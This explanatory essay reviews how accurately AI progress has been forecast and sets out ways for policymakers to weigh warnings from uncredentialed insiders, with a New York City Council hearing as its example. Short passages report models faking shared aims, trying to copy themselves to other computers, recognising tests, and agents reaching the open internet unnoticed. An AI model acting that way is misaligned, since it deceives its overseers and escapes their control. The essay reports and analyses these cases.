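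| LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd, well above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

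Task length here means how long the task would take a skilled person. Todd did better on that measure, predicting 6 hours.

He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress most over the previous 18 months. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were the main group to be too optimistic, though only slightly. He thinks a listener would have done well to assume that whatever the leaders promised in six months would take six to 18 months.

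The biggest surprise was in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences estimated when AI would solve a major open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. Their median answer was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. He adds that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. He had given AI only a 7% chance of solving a problem comparable to the Millennium Prize problems by the end of 2027.

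Todd's conclusion fits a view he already held, since he had argued in March 2025 that human-level AI by 2030 was a serious possibility, and he chose which forecasts to examine. But the outcomes are public, and he includes his own worst misses. Forecasters generally underestimated what AI can do and how much people pay for it, but he points out that most, himself included, correctly expected little effect on economic growth and employment so far.

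Some forecasts of AI capabilities have been close. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examines a survey in which the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%. The actual score was 40.7%. The same forecasters were 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, and 7 points too high on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair. They were predicting only about a year ahead, and they had fresh evidence of fast progress because a new OpenAI model had just raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%.

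Company leaders look much worse in AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), which tracks the "loudest" public predictions. Of the five settled by August 2026, only the prediction of an olympiad gold medal came true. Three of the four misses were Dario Amodei's prediction that AI would soon write 90% of code, Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year. The fourth was Geoffrey Hinton's prediction about radiologists.

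The two results differ partly because the ledger records only whether a prediction came true on time, while Todd looks at how far off it was. If a leader promises something in six months and delivers it in 12, the prediction is a miss in the ledger but fairly good by Todd's standard. For a legislator deciding whether to prepare for a technology, a forecast that is six months too early is a much smaller problem than one that is decades too late. The ledger probably also makes the leaders look worse by selecting predictions that drew attention, since cautious forecasts draw less.

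### The record of *Situational Awareness*

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner (2024) made his forecasts by extending trends. He estimated that the computing power used to train the best models was growing about 3.2-fold (half an order of magnitude) a year, and that better algorithms were adding an equal gain. Together, these increase what he called effective compute tenfold each year. He also counted gains from giving models tools and more time to work. He wrote that he had relied on public information, his own ideas, general knowledge of the field and San Francisco gossip, so readers could check most of the numbers without inside access.

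People have since graded the essay several times. In *Situational Awareness: A One-Year Retrospective*, Delisle (2025) compared the essay's numbers with public data and found that they "mostly check out", but warned that such work is noisy. For *How did Leo do* (2026), Jamie Harris had Claude compare the essay's main claims with the evidence up to March. In June, *Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard* (2026) rated three of eight predictions on track, one wrong, two open and two too early to grade.

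| Claim in the essay | What graders found |
|---|---|
| Effective compute grows about tenfold a year | Roughly right |
| Investment in AI accelerates towards a trillion dollars | On track, and ahead of his projections |
| AI masters GPQA, a graduate-level science test, within a generation or two of models | Right; the best score rose from about 60% to 94% by May 2026 |
| Models outpace college graduates by 2025 or 2026 | On track |
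| Freely available models fall away, leaving the US with a lasting lead | Wrong; the best Chinese ones were three to six months behind |
| AI can do an AI researcher's job by 2027 | Open in June 2026 |
| The US government starts its own AGI project by 2027 or 2028 | Open, with no such project by June 2026 |

Some of these grades depend on how the grader reads the claim. One reader objected that models several months behind are still too far back to disprove a lasting US lead. The essay forecast $100 billion in annualised AI revenue by mid-2026. Harris called this Aschenbrenner's clearest miss, because the most generous figure in March was $60 billion, but by Todd's count OpenAI and Anthropic together reached $100 billion in July. The forecast was almost exactly right if it was about the whole industry, but too high if it was about a single company, since Anthropic, the largest, was earning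 at a rate of about $65 billion in September.

*Aschenbrenner's Receipts* rated Aschenbrenner's technical forecasts above his political ones and gives examples of both. He expected models to improve a great deal by spending longer on a problem before answering, and OpenAI released its first model of this kind within months. He also correctly expected a shortage of electricity to hold back new data centres. But the government loosened its controls on chip exports when he had expected it to tighten them, and the coalition of democracies he expected to develop AI together did not form.

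The objection that Aschenbrenner was writing outside his field holds up fairly well. His age was a poor reason to dismiss the essay, because readers who ignored it for that reason would have missed a more accurate forecast of AI progress than most of Todd's panel made a year later.

The reviews are less independent than they look. Harris's review and the two-year scorecard both relied heavily on Claude for research, and the scorecard grew out of a comment on Harris's post. If Claude misread the essay or overlooked some evidence, both could contain the same error.

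### Kokotajlo's two scenarios

Daniel Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 Looks Like* in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared and before he had worked at an AI company. It tells the story of AI year by year up to 2026. *Evaluating What 2026 Looks Like So Far* (2025) assessed 35 of its predictions for 2022 to 2024 and rated 19 as right, nine as partly right or ambiguous, and seven as wrong. The share rated right fell from seven of nine for 2022 to seven of 16 for 2024, as one would expect when each year of a story builds on the last.

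The grader thought Kokotajlo had been more accurate about technical matters than about society, and if anything too cautious about what AI would be able to do. The grading took about an hour and relied mostly on intuition. The grader changed several scores after discussing them with Eli Lifland, who later wrote *AI 2027* with Kokotajlo and others.

Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, went through Kokotajlo's essay with him. Kokotajlo had expected models to write "notes to self" as they worked, and developers to organise them into "bureaucracies" that check each other's work. Both are now standard, known as chain of thought and agent frameworks. He foresaw American restrictions on selling chips to China but dated them to 2024, two years later than they came. He expected hundreds of millions of people to be talking to chatbots by 2026, and by his account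 the number is in the billions.

Kokotajlo wrongly expected AI propaganda to split the internet into separate political worlds, new factories to ease the chip shortage by 2024, and developers to create agents by training language models to play games. He told Collier that he "kind of got lucky with nailing the exact years".

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a similar scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) concluded that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. At that rate, a year of the scenario's progress would take about 18 months. For instance, they had predicted that AI would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%. They also forecast revenue of $18 billion for OpenAI, slightly below the actual figure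 of about $20 billion.

They later raised the figure to about 75%. By August, with more data, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put it between 70% and 90%. An outside count, *AI 2027 Tracker* (2026), listed 27 of the scenario's 53 predictions as confirmed, ahead of schedule or on track, four as behind, and the rest as emerging or not yet testable. Todd considers *AI 2027* one of the most accurate forecasts he looked at, but he uses its authors' own estimate of the pace of progress.

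The scenario described the course of events its authors thought most likely, but their median dates were later. Kokotajlo has also revised his dates repeatedly. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that his median for when AI could replace a company's software engineers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August it was November 2027, while Lifland's was January 2030. Good forecasters revise often, but this lets admirers and critics each pick the date that suits them. The fair method is to score every forecast as it stood on the day he made it.

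In November, the authors found that they too had underestimated AI. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because AI was doing some of the work. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that this put the speed-up from AI five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given a speed-up that large less than a 4% chance. If METR is right, that forecast would score at least 0.92, almost as bad as the superforecasters' score on the olympiad. METR's estimate is uncertain, though, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace.

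### The sceptics' record

Well-known sceptics have made some bad forecasts about AI. Aschenbrenner points out that the Turing Award winner Yann LeCun said in 2022 that even "GPT-5000" would be unable to reason about certain physical interactions, such as what happens to an object on a table when someone pushes the table. GPT-4 could do it the next year. The economist Bryan Caplan, who had won all his previous public bets on other subjects, bet in January 2023 that no AI would get an A on his exams by 2029. GPT-4 got an A two months later.

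In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted the kind of progress that AI went on to make in mathematics. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and perhaps the best-known critic of AI hype, called this "pure fantasy", but was proved wrong within about 15 months.

Aschenbrenner and Todd chose these examples to show that sceptics get things wrong, so the examples don't show how often sceptics are wrong. Marcus has had successes too. At the start of 2025, he predicted that AGI would not arrive that year, and that companies would hype AI agents that remained unreliable except perhaps in narrow uses. The ledger's verdicts on Musk and Altman suggest that he forecast that year better than they did. *AI 2027* also described the agents of 2025 as impressive in theory but unreliable in practice, so one of the loudest sceptics largely agreed with one of the most prominent alarmist forecasts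 about the near future.

Sceptics seem to have done best when they predicted that AI would be slow to change the economy, or that a company would miss its own deadline. They did worst when they predicted that AI would never manage a particular task. Someone who says AI will never do a task has to be right about every future model, so a listener should ask for a date and a probability, as with any other forecast.

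### How much a good record proves

Few of these successes and failures are independent of each other. Language models improved at reasoning faster than people expected, and that alone could account for most of the results on the four AI questions in the 2022 tournament. If the four questions were independent, the results would have been about 65 times more probable under the experts' forecasts than under the superforecasters', which would almost settle which group to trust on AI. If the results reflect a single surprise, the ratio is probably between 2 and 4.

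Forecasters who tend to expect fast progress will look skilful whenever progress is fast, whether or not they are. Their forecasts are more convincing if they also correctly predicted that something would not happen. In 2021, Kokotajlo predicted that by 2026 AI would not have raised economic growth and self-driving cars would not have arrived. The first prediction was right, but the second looks wrong, because robotaxis now carry paying passengers in several American cities.

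Famous successes are a biased sample as well. If 1,000 people each made ten predictions by tossing a coin, about 11 would get at least nine right, and journalists would interview those 11. *What 2026 Looks Like* became widely known partly because so much of it came true, so its success is weaker evidence than it seems. *AI 2027* is a better test, because its author was already well known and people began checking it as soon as it appeared. Events have moved somewhat more slowly than it predicted, but it has been much closer than most of the alternatives.

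Whether experts or professional forecasters were more accurate has also varied. In August 2021, professional forecasters predicted how well AI would do on the MATH test by June 2022. Their estimates were much too low, but according to Aschenbrenner, the typical machine learning researcher's estimate was even lower. A year later, the tournament's experts gave higher and more accurate estimates than its superforecasters.

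### From capabilities to catastrophe

Forecasting what AI can do is different from forecasting whether it will kill people. In the tournament, the median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. The institute compared people's accuracy on the 38 settled questions with their views on various long-term risks, and the correlations were all close to zero. So the tournament gives no reason to prefer either figure, although 38 questions may be too few to reveal a modest link.

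Aschenbrenner and Kokotajlo both predicted AI's abilities well, but Aschenbrenner called alignment a solvable problem, while Kokotajlo told the New York Times in 2024 that there was a 70% chance that AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity. Their accurate forecasts of computing power and test scores cannot show which of them is right about the danger.

A good record on AI progress can still support part of a catastrophe forecast. The forecaster in the earlier example reached a 10% chance of extinction by starting from a 50% chance that AI will help to build superintelligence within ten years. If the forecaster's record persuades a listener to raise that 50% to 90%, the chance of extinction rises to 18%. The record doesn't support the estimates for losing control and for everyone dying as a result, and a critic can still argue that either is far too high.

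People can already check some predictions that fall between capability and catastrophe. *AI 2027* predicted a model with dangerous hacking skills in early 2027, but according to the tracker, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of unknown software flaws about a year earlier. Aschenbrenner expected models to do roughly what their developers meant in most situations. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* says this has probably held up worst of all his claims, citing experiments in which models pretended to share their developers' aims or tried to copy themselves to other computers. Forecasters who keep making such predictions will build a record on questions much closer to the one that worries people, which is whether AI will cause a catastrophe.

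## How policymakers can evaluate a forecast from someone without credentials

Officials often have to respond to a forecast long before anyone can tell whether it was accurate, and the forecaster may have neither a track record nor a relevant degree. Intelligence agencies, courts and risk analysts have faced similar problems for decades and developed procedures for them. None of these procedures was designed for AI forecasts, and each has weaknesses, but officials can use parts of all of them.

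### How forecasts reach officials

In May 2025, US vice president JD Vance told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat that he had read *AI 2027*, published the month before. Its best-known author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had been a doctoral student in philosophy before he worked on AI. Douthat had interviewed Kokotajlo a week earlier for a podcast, which the Times headlined *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (Douthat, 2025). Vance said he had not listened to the interview, so he seems to have judged the forecast mainly from the text. When Douthat asked whether the government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, partly because China might not pause.

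The New York City Council heard directly from forecasters on 5 October 2026. It was the first hearing of all 51 members since 2022, and they were considering 10 bills to regulate AI in the city, according to *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’* (Stan, 2026). Jacob Coxon came voluntarily, while Kokotajlo and Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, testified remotely under subpoena. Turner put the chance of an AI takeover at "roughly one in three".

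Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta also sent witnesses. According to *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight* (Chen, 2026), Anthropic chose the head of its Frontier Red Team, which looks for dangerous abilities in models, and the other three chose policy staff. When the council's speaker, Julie Menin, asked about the chance of catastrophe, one answer was "I don't know", which Clark (2026) used in a headline.

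That may have been honest, since there is no accepted way to calculate the number, but it was also convenient for companies that face lawsuits. A month earlier, Evan Hubinger had publicly given a figure of more than 10%. The council could have asked Anthropic's witness whether the company had its own estimate and, if not, how it decided which risks were acceptable.

New York City's public advocate, Jumaane Williams, asked AI companies which guardrail they would "push back the hardest" against, according to the press release *NYC PUBLIC ADVOCATE QUESTIONS A.I. INDUSTRY LEADERS ABOUT DANGERS AND SAFEGUARDS* (New York City Public Advocate, 2026). Candid answers would show which rules burden the companies most. But a company that guessed why he was asking could name a rule it didn't mind, and a burdensome rule isn't always useful.

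BetaNYC's *NYC Council hearing transcripts* lists 106 speakers in just over ten hours. That averages less than six minutes each, including council members' questions, so members could not have examined any forecast in depth that day.

### Rating the source and the information separately

Intelligence officers also receive alarming reports from people they can't fully trust. NATO members rate reports using the Admiralty code, which grew out of British naval intelligence. It gives each report a letter for the reliability of its source and a number for the credibility of its content.

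| Letter | Source | Number | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Confirmed by other sources |
| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtful |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Reliability cannot be judged | 6 | Truth cannot be judged |

A letter rates the source's reliability and a number rates the claim's credibility, so a known liar's news can be rated E1 if satellite photographs confirm it, and a trusted agent's rumour can be rated A5 if it contradicts everything else. An official could give Coxon one letter and his claims different numbers. His report that colleagues fear extinction might get a 1, because Hubinger and others confirmed it. His forecast of lost control would get a 6, which means its truth cannot be judged.

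In practice, people tend to merge the two ratings. In 1975, the psychologist Michael Samet found that many US Army intelligence officers did not treat them as independent. The officers also differed widely in how likely they thought a report with a given rating was to be true. Daniel Irwin and David Mandel reviewed this and later research in *Improving Information Evaluation for Intelligence Production* (2019). They noted that raters tend to choose matching pairs such as B2 or C3, and criticised the code for leaving terms like "usually reliable" undefined.

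In two experiments, Mandel, Irwin and colleagues later asked 52 professional analysts to estimate, from ratings alone, how likely information was to be accurate. The more the letter and the number conflicted, the less the analysts agreed with each other, and the less consistent they were when they saw the same rating again. The code therefore works worst for the reports that need two ratings, such as a plausible claim from a doubtful source.

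Some merging of judgments about the speaker and the claim is reasonable, since a surprising claim is evidence about its source. But an official who records only a combined impression can't later tell which judgment was wrong. Irwin and Mandel preferred numerical probabilities to the code's verbal labels, and an official could assign one to each claim and keep a separate note about the speaker.

### The courts' test for expert evidence

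American judges decide whether a jury may hear an expert's testimony. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court told them to look at the expert's method. It suggested asking whether the theory can be tested and has been, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often the method gives wrong answers, what standards control its use, and whether the field generally accepts it. Federal rules allow an expert to qualify through experience as well as education, so a witness without a degree can qualify.

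A forecast of human extinction fails almost all of these tests, because nobody knows the error rate of any method for making such a forecast. A company's assurance that it will be able to control superintelligence also fails them. Coxon's claim that models recognise when someone is testing them does much better, because researchers can measure how often models do this and how often the measurement is wrong.

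How well the criteria work depends on the people who apply them. Sophia Gatowski and colleagues surveyed 400 state judges and reported in 2001 that only about one in 20 clearly understood what it means for a theory to be falsifiable. Legislators would probably do no better without help.

Courts and legislatures also differ in what happens when they exclude weak evidence. The families in *Daubert* had to prove that the drug caused harm, and they lost when the appeals court rejected their experts. A legislature that refuses to hear weak evidence about AI has not shown that AI is safe, and companies will keep building more capable models. The *Daubert* questions are therefore more useful for deciding how much weight a forecast deserves than for deciding whether officials should listen to it.

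### Testing experts on questions with known answers

The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a way to test experts instead of judging their qualifications. An analyst asks each expert questions from their field whose answers the analyst knows or will soon know. For each question, the experts give a range that they think has a 5% chance of being too high and a 5% chance of being too low. About 90% of the true answers should then fall inside the ranges.

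Suppose only 14 of 20 do. Someone whose ranges were really 90% ranges would do that badly or worse about 1% of the time, so this expert gets a calibration score of roughly 0.01. (Cooke's own test also looks at where in the range the answers fall.) Experts get a separate information score for giving narrow ranges, because anyone can be right by saying "between zero and a trillion". The analyst then combines their forecasts on the question that matters, using these weights:

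weight ∝ calibration score × information score

For example, a cautious expert with scores of 0.4 and 1 gets a weight of 0.4, while an overconfident one with scores of 0.01 and 3 gets 0.03. The cautious expert gets 93% of their combined weight. Analysts usually also set a minimum calibration score and give no weight to anyone below it.

Scientists used the method to advise officials on the Caribbean island of Montserrat after its volcano began erupting in 1995. Abigail Colson and Cooke later reviewed 33 studies with 320 experts, and about seven in ten of the experts scored below 0.05 for calibration. In most of these studies, weighting the experts by performance gave better results than weighting them equally, even on questions that were not used to set the weights.

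This method suits an uncredentialed forecaster, because a 27-year-old answers the same test questions as a Nobel laureate. A council could ask Coxon, his critics and the companies for ranges on AI models' hacking test scores next spring, or on the number of security incidents that companies will report by June. But the weights are useful only if skill at the test questions carries over to the main one. Forecasters have no past AI catastrophes to practise on, as volcanologists have past eruptions, and in the 2022 forecasting tournament, accuracy on short-term questions had almost no correlation with views on extinction. The method would therefore help a council decide whom to believe about next year's models, but not about extinction.

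### Asking opponents what would change their minds

Policymakers can also ask people who disagree to work out why. In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people with opposing views on AI for a project called *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The worried group, all experts on the subject, gave a 20% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. Together, the two groups looked for what researchers call cruxes, which here meant questions that events would settle by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most.

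Neither group moved much towards the other. One of the best cruxes was whether METR, which evaluates AI models, or a similar organisation would conclude before 2030 that a model could copy itself, gather resources and avoid shutdown. The participants expected the answer to narrow the 20-point gap between the groups by only about one percentage point. They disagreed much less about the next thousand years, when the sceptics gave a 30% chance of severe harm to humanity from AI and the worried group gave 40%. Much of the dispute was therefore about timing.

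The exercise failed to produce agreement, but it gives a legislator a useful question for any witness: what could happen in the next year or two that would change your estimate, and by how much? The answers also have to fit together. Suppose a sceptic gives a 1% chance of catastrophe and a 25% chance that a model escapes its developers' control for a week by 2028. If the sceptic would move to 2.5% after an escape, they must move to 0.5% without one:

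0.25 × 2.5% + 0.75 × 0.5% = 1%

Forecasters contradict themselves if they say that an AI escape would raise their estimate of the risk but that the absence of one would leave it unchanged. A legislator can notice this without technical training. Some honest people will make this mistake because they are unused to thinking this way, so the legislator should let them correct their answers.

### Outsiders with inside access

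None of these procedures solves the problem that companies control the evidence. One remedy is for companies to give outsiders access to it. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that it had begun to give a METR team access similar to an employee's. It said that evaluators need expertise and must be independent, which includes owning no shares in the company they evaluate.

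The first large result was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the source of the estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent 11 weeks at the company with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, who held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power and the use of AI. METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models.

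Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests had grown at 1.9 times their earlier rate. Other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including other companies' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. A legislator should probably remember "somewhat faster, perhaps twice as fast, and mostly because of AI" rather than any single number.

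The arrangement let Anthropic remove any non-public information from the published report. METR was allowed to disclose any removals, and it wrote that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. Readers can see METR's conclusion and some of its data, but they have to trust METR about the rest, much as they had to trust Coxon.

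Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had set a higher standard six weeks earlier in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). She wrote that outside scientists should be able to judge the evidence for themselves and should have to trust only that evaluators are not lying. If evaluators published only a verdict, nobody could tell rigorous evaluators from those who were too friendly to the company. She also doubted that there was much to verify yet, because companies' safety claims are too vague to confirm or refute.

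*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not. METR says that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would normally have a conflict of interest, and that Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time.

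These are good reasons to want a regulator with legal powers, but METR's published findings don't look like those of a captive evaluator. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a weak staff survey. In November, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

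Access also revealed a difference between the company's public and private statements. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic said in its public August report that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that it seemed plausible the company had exceeded it. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied 1.97. Coxon had said that senior people choose calmer words for the public, and this is a documented case of something similar, though it concerns the speed of research rather than fear of extinction.

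An outside check can also make claims it didn't test seem more credible. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wrote that a naive extrapolation from METR's report put full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without human help, less than a year away. He added that if it came that quickly, it would likely kill everyone. METR measured the speed-up only up to October. The extrapolation and the deaths are forecasts that go beyond that measurement, and a legislator should ask for separate evidence for each.

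### Coxon's claims without his name

A council could apply parts of all these procedures to Coxon. A staff member would first split his posts and testimony into single claims and remove his name, age, employers and more colourful phrases. The table shows six claims edited this way, from the thread in which he resigned and his testimony to the council.

| Claim | Kind | What would help to confirm it | Does it rest on his word? |
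|---|---|---|---|
| AI writes most of the companies' code, and staff no longer check it very carefully | Observation | Records of which code people reviewed before using it | Yes, until someone sees the records |
| Senior people express fear in private and sound calmer in public | Observation and report of belief | Confidential interviews with staff, one at a time | Yes |
| AI systems will soon be able to "hack anything" | Prediction | Dated tests against well-defended networks | No |
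| On the current path, humanity will more likely than not lose control of AI | Prediction | Nothing directly; escapes from test environments, and how quickly developers notice, are partial evidence | No |
| The Hugging Face attack has made agreements between US companies to slow down more viable | Political judgment | Agreements with specific terms | No |
| A temporary ban on improving models may be necessary | Recommendation | Evidence about what a ban would cost and prevent | No |

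Council members would then read the list and write down how likely each factual claim is to be true and what evidence they would want. The staff should add the companies' claims to the same list. According to Associated Press' *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026), the companies' witnesses stressed that they were "laser-focused on safety". If the list omitted the company's name, members might notice that this claim is about intentions and that they would need records of delayed releases or rejected plans to check it.

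Some members would recognise Coxon's claims anyway, since his posts were widely read. Removing his name can still help, because it makes them write down a judgment about the claim before they discuss him. Huber and colleagues' experiment with the Nobel laureate's paper suggests this matters even for people who know the subject well. The person who rewrites the claims could drop an awkward qualification, so the witness should check the list before members see it.

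To evaluate the first two rows, policymakers need to put the speaker's name back. They can't judge "I hear the same people express fear privately" without knowing who "I" is and whom he could have overheard. Coxon's three years inside the two companies make him a useful witness here, though less so on Anthropic, where his stay was short. The claim about unchecked code matters more for the council's immediate work and is easier to settle, because a legislator could ask each company what share of last month's code went into use without a person reading it.

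Restoring Coxon's name adds little to the evaluation of the two predictions. He trained models, so he may have a better idea than most people of what they will soon be able to do. But he has no well-known record of forecasts like Kokotajlo's, and his job gave him no experience of systems that permanently escape human control.

The wording of the fourth row also needs care, because Coxon gave losing control a probability of more than half but told the council only that it "could end in human extinction". He gave no date, and because his forecast applies only "on the current path", it can't be wrong if governments change course. A council member could ask him for a date, a separate probability for extinction, and a description of what would count as losing control. Turner's one in three and Hubinger's 10% each refer to a different event, so averaging the three numbers would make no sense.

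Events have given some support to the fifth row. Cotra reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both said they had slowed some of their training after the summer's incidents to improve safety. But each company was describing its own decision, which it could soon reverse, rather than a binding agreement.

Sorting claims this way also changes how policymakers assess other witnesses. Kokotajlo told the council that OpenAI took days to discover that its agents had reached the open internet. He had left the company two years before this happened, so his time there adds little weight to the claim, and the council should look at the published investigations instead. Turner said he had sent Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, 25 pages of contract terms and oversight measures to try to stop a deal with the Pentagon. He was describing his own actions, and the document would confirm at least part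 of his account.

Two days after the resignation, Marcus (2026) drew a similar distinction in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*. He wrote that some of what Coxon said was true and some speculative, and that Coxon was in a position to speak to only part of it. He accepted Coxon's account of what people at the companies think, and defended him against critics who had misrepresented his time at Anthropic or called him an entry-level employee.

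Marcus rejected the forecast because, he said, Coxon had not explained how a superintelligent machine wanting to take over would lead to the death of every human being. This is a good objection, and it applies to any speaker. Marcus had to guess that Coxon was relying on something like the argument in Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book, but a council can ask the forecaster to explain their reasoning.

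Marcus was less careful elsewhere in the same article, where he called Coxon an apparent "card-carrying member" of the "Doomer" party and argued that talk of doom had made the leading companies richer. The companies may have profited, but that has no bearing on whether models are dangerous. On the day of the hearing, Moriarty (2026) reported for Fox Business that Marcus himself expects AI to cause deaths and thinks self-regulation is not enough. He and Coxon could therefore support some of the same bills even though they disagree completely about extinction.

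### How likely a warning has to be

Before officials act on a warning, they only have to decide whether it is likely enough to justify a particular step, not whether it is true. How likely it must be depends on the step's downsides and how much good it would do.

Suppose an inquiry would cost $50 million. If the warning is right, there will be a $100 billion loss, perhaps from an AI-driven attack on hospitals and power grids, and the inquiry would prevent 1% of it. That saves $1 billion. If the warning is wrong, the $50 million buys nothing. The inquiry pays if the chance that the warning is right, p, satisfies:

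p × $1 billion > $50 million

So p has to be more than 5%. In general, the threshold is:

cost ÷ (share of the loss prevented × size of the loss)

The legislator whose estimate of the risk rose from 10% to 31% after one researcher's warning should support this inquiry, and could have supported it before hearing her. A colleague whose estimate rose from 1% to 4% should not, but a slightly stronger warning, with a likelihood ratio of 5.3 instead of 4, would be enough, so the two can agree about what would settle the vote even if they disagree about the danger.

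The same warning can justify one measure and not another. If a temporary ban cost $15 billion and prevented 20% of the same loss, it would be worth the cost only if the warning had more than a 75% chance of being right. Someone who gives the warning a 30% chance should therefore fund the inquiry and reject this ban, although Coxon's critics often treat believing his warning and supporting a ban as the same thing.

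The share of the loss prevented is usually the least reliable estimate. If the inquiry prevented 0.1% of the loss instead of 1%, the threshold would rise from 5% to 50%. Campaigners tend to argue about the size of the danger, so officials should press them on how much the proposed measure would reduce it.

A 5% threshold also means that most inquiries near it will find nothing. Twenty of them would cost $1 billion and, on average, one would save $1 billion. Voters may see the other 19 as a waste of money, and a politician who expects that will demand a probability much higher than 5%.

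### Time, vast losses and skilled persuaders

Most officials would object that they have no time for these procedures. The full set could take months, and a council member also has to deal with housing, schools and policing. Staff can do much of the sorting, and some legislatures have had their own experts. The US Congress funded an Office of Technology Assessment until 1995. A city council probably couldn't afford anything similar.

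A policymaker can use the threshold to decide when to stop studying a forecast. The legislator at 31% would drop below 5% only after seeing evidence more than eight times as likely if the warning were false as if it were true. Unless someone is likely to find such evidence, more study is unlikely to change the vote on the inquiry, and the time would be better spent on a measure where the decision is close. An official with only ten minutes could ask the witness for a date, a probability and an event that would change that probability. The answers wouldn't replace a proper evaluation, but someone else could check the forecast later.

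A more serious objection is that a large enough claimed loss would justify anything. If officials valued each of eight billion lives at $10 million, extinction would cost $80 quadrillion. With the same 1% reduction, the $50 million inquiry would be worth its cost if the warning had a one in 16 million chance of being right. Almost any stranger's warning of extinction could meet that standard. Yudkowsky named this problem "Pascal's mugging" in 2007, after Blaise Pascal's argument that even a small chance of eternal reward makes it worth believing in God.

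Nobody can estimate a measure's effect on risk to within one part in 16 million. An inquiry might reduce the risk slightly, or it might increase it by convincing a rival country to move faster. If these effects were equally likely and equally large, the inquiry would have no expected benefit, however many lives were at stake. Officials can also start with losses that people have some experience estimating. The inquiry passes a cost-benefit test that counts only a $100 billion loss, so a council can support it without putting a dollar value on extinction. A measure that passes only when extinction is counted needs better evidence that the danger is real and that the measure would reduce it.

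It would also be a mistake never to count extinction. Pascal's mugging is about tiny probabilities, so invoking it doesn't answer Hubinger's 10% estimate. Someone who thinks he is roughly right has good reason to support costly measures. Officials who can't agree about this may still agree on measures that would help in less extreme cases. Slow Boring's *Politicians need to take AI progress seriously* points out that house fires seem a minor problem in the US partly because governments set up fire departments and wrote building codes. It argues that AI might stall, bring disaster or cause an ordinary economic upheaval, and that preparation would matter a great deal in the last case too.

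Officials who listen to uncredentialed people may end up listening to whoever is most persuasive. Scott Alexander's worry about being talked into anything applies to councils as well as readers, and once people know that a dramatic resignation leads to a hearing, more of them may stage a resignation. But skilled persuaders can have credentials too. Three of the four company witnesses at the New York hearing held policy jobs, which usually involve making a company's case to governments.

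A council could reduce the advantage of a good speaker by requiring every witness to submit a page of dated predictions and a list of supporting documents a week before the hearing. It could publish the predictions and check them a year later. A clever persuader could still pick easy predictions, and a frightened employee might have documents that they can't legally share. Menin's offer to hear employees confidentially helps with the second problem, provided someone independent checks who they are and what they had access to. The council can also limit the damage from being fooled by responding to any single warning first with an inquiry that has a fixed budget and a closing date.
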